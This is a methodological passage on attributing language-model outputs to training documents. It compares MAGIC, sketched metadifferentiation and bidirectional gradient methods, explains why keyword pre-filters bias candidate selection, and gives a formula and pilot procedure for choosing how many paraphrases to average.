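*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the training run. It starts with the query gradient of the finished model and works backwards through every training step, adding up what each document's weight contributed. Each number to be explained needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The mean over 50 rewordings is one number, so it needs only one pass.

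Averaging paraphrases into a single measurement could make MAGIC, a more accurate attribution method, practical. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared each method's predictions with the changes measured in 400 retraining runs. The rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their experiments because it scales poorly to many queries, but that objection doesn't apply to a single averaged measurement. MAGIC requires control of the training run, so for an open-weight model with only a final checkpoint, it can attribute behaviour only to data used in later fine-tuning.

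Separate scores take a lot of compute with this method, but they can be approximated. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) estimate the scores for all the queries from a limited number of backward passes, each of which can measure any weighted sum of queries. They used 500 queries on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, and tested how well the estimates predicted the effect of removing 1 percent of the data. The average correlation was 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100, compared with more than 0.99 when every query had its own pass. Rewordings of one completion may have more in common than these queries did, so fewer passes may be enough, but nobody seems to have tried it.

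A simpler compromise is to divide the 50 rewordings into ten groups of five and run one pass per group. The mean of the ten results is the exact averaged score, and their spread gives a standard error. The ten passes together take 30 to 50 times as much compute as training, a fifth of what 50 separate passes would take.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* takes ten gradient steps from the original model to make the completion more likely, and another ten from the original model to make it less likely. It then computes every training document's loss under both altered models and ranks documents by the absolute difference. To average over rewordings, each step can use the mean gradient of all 50 rewordings. This raises the number of gradients from 20 to 1,000, which is negligible next to the 20 million loss computations.

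For this estimator, averaging over rewordings before scoring can rank documents differently from averaging the scores afterward. If a document's loss difference is 0.2 for one rewording and −0.2 for another, the average of the two absolute scores is 0.2. Taking the steps on both rewordings together would give a score near zero, because the differences would roughly cancel. This joint score is closer to the paraphrase-averaged measurement.

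### When a keyword filter chooses the candidates

A common way to reduce computation on the training side is to score only documents that a keyword search has selected. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF scores. TF-IDF adds up a weight for each word that a document shares with the query, with larger weights for rarer words. BM25 is a variant of this method.

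If the search uses the original completion, the wording bias returns before averaging begins. For the completion "Ibuprofen may ease the pain, but check with your doctor first if you take blood thinners", one relevant training document might read "Anyone on warfarin should ask a pharmacist before using Advil". Warfarin is a blood thinner and Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, but the two texts have no words in common. The document's TF-IDF score is zero, so the filter drops it. It never gets an influence score, even if the measurement averages over 50 rewordings.

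Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter "significantly biases the results" and hides some of the most interesting cases, in which the model generalises between texts with few words in common. It doesn't hide all of them, since the top document in the filtered search for the shutdown dialogue was a thematically related monologue in which the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue with one another.

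The fix is to run the keyword search once for each rewording, merge the lists, and score every document on the merged list against the averaged gradient. A rewording such as "People on anticoagulants should ask a pharmacist before using ibuprofen" shares seven words with the Advil document, so a search with it may retrieve that document.

Fifty keyword searches take little compute, but the merged list can be long. With 10,000 documents per list, it has at most 500,000 documents, or 5 percent of the 10 million. If each list after the first adds only 2,000 new documents, the total is 108,000, and the repaired search needs about 11 times as many training gradients as the original filtered search. In the worst case, it needs 50 times as many. Taking the top 200 from each list would keep the total within 10,000, but a document that matches several rewordings moderately well could then rank too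 low to appear on any list.

The repaired filter still excludes documents that share no useful words with any rewording, and it favours documents that match the paraphraser's vocabulary. Scoring 10,000 random documents from outside the merged list is a partial check. If the filter wrongly excluded 1,000 of the 10 million documents that would have ranked in the top ten or just below it, the sample would contain about one of them. The check can reveal a badly biased filter, but it will usually miss a single important document. An unfiltered search, such as TrackStar's search of 365 million examples, avoids the problem.

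### Choosing the number of rewordings

In a full search that averages the gradients first, there is little computational reason to limit the number of rewordings, $K$. Choosing $K$ carefully matters more when people have to check the rewordings or when the estimator needs a separate pass for each one. The gains diminish as $K$ grows, but the useful number varies between completions, and a pilot run can estimate it.

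The relevant quantity is how much the difference between two documents' scores varies from one rewording to the next. Both documents face the same rewordings, so a rewording with a large gradient may raise both scores without changing their order. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference and $e$ is the standard error one is willing to accept, then

$$K \geq \left(\frac{s_d}{e}\right)^2$$

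For example, suppose one document leads another by 0.01 on average, and the lead has a standard deviation of 0.03 across rewordings. Reducing the standard error to half the lead, or 0.005, takes $(0.03/0.005)^2 = 36$ rewordings.

Settling the order of every pair of documents is usually impractical. Grosse and colleagues found that the largest influences roughly follow a power law, so the gaps between adjacent scores shrink further down the ranking. If scores fall with the square root of rank, the gap between first and second place is about 20 times the gap between tenth and eleventh. With the same $s_d$, separating the second pair takes about 400 times as many rewordings. It makes more sense to choose the smallest gap that would matter to the investigation and treat closer documents as tied.

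A pilot for the search of 10 million documents could go as follows:

1. Collect ten rewordings from separate requests to the paraphraser, and apply the usual filters.
2. Pick 100,000 training documents at random, which is 1 percent of the full search. Add a few thousand from the merged keyword lists, because a random sample will contain few of the strongest documents.
3. Score these documents on each rewording separately.
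4. Take the 20 documents with the highest means. For each pair, compute the difference on every rewording and the standard deviation of those differences.
5. Set $e$ to half the smallest lead that matters, and use a typical $s_d$ from step 4 to calculate $K$.
6. In the full run, score two random halves of the rewordings separately. Average the two scores for the final ranking, and compare the top tens from the two halves. If they differ by more than the investigation can tolerate, add rewordings.

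Ten rewordings give a rough estimate of $s_d$, with an error of about 25 percent if the differences are roughly normal. Since $K$ depends on $s_d^2$, the number of rewordings needed could easily be 20 or 55 when the calculation gives 36. Rounding up is sensible when extra rewordings take little compute. The calculation doesn't account for the paraphraser's bias.

Sometimes one rewording causes most of the spread, which raises the number of rewordings required by the formula by hundreds. It is better to read that rewording first. If it changes the meaning or copies a long phrase from a training document, the investigator can replace it and repeat the calculation. If nothing is wrong with it, it should stay, because removing rewordings for their scores alone would let the investigator choose the ranking.
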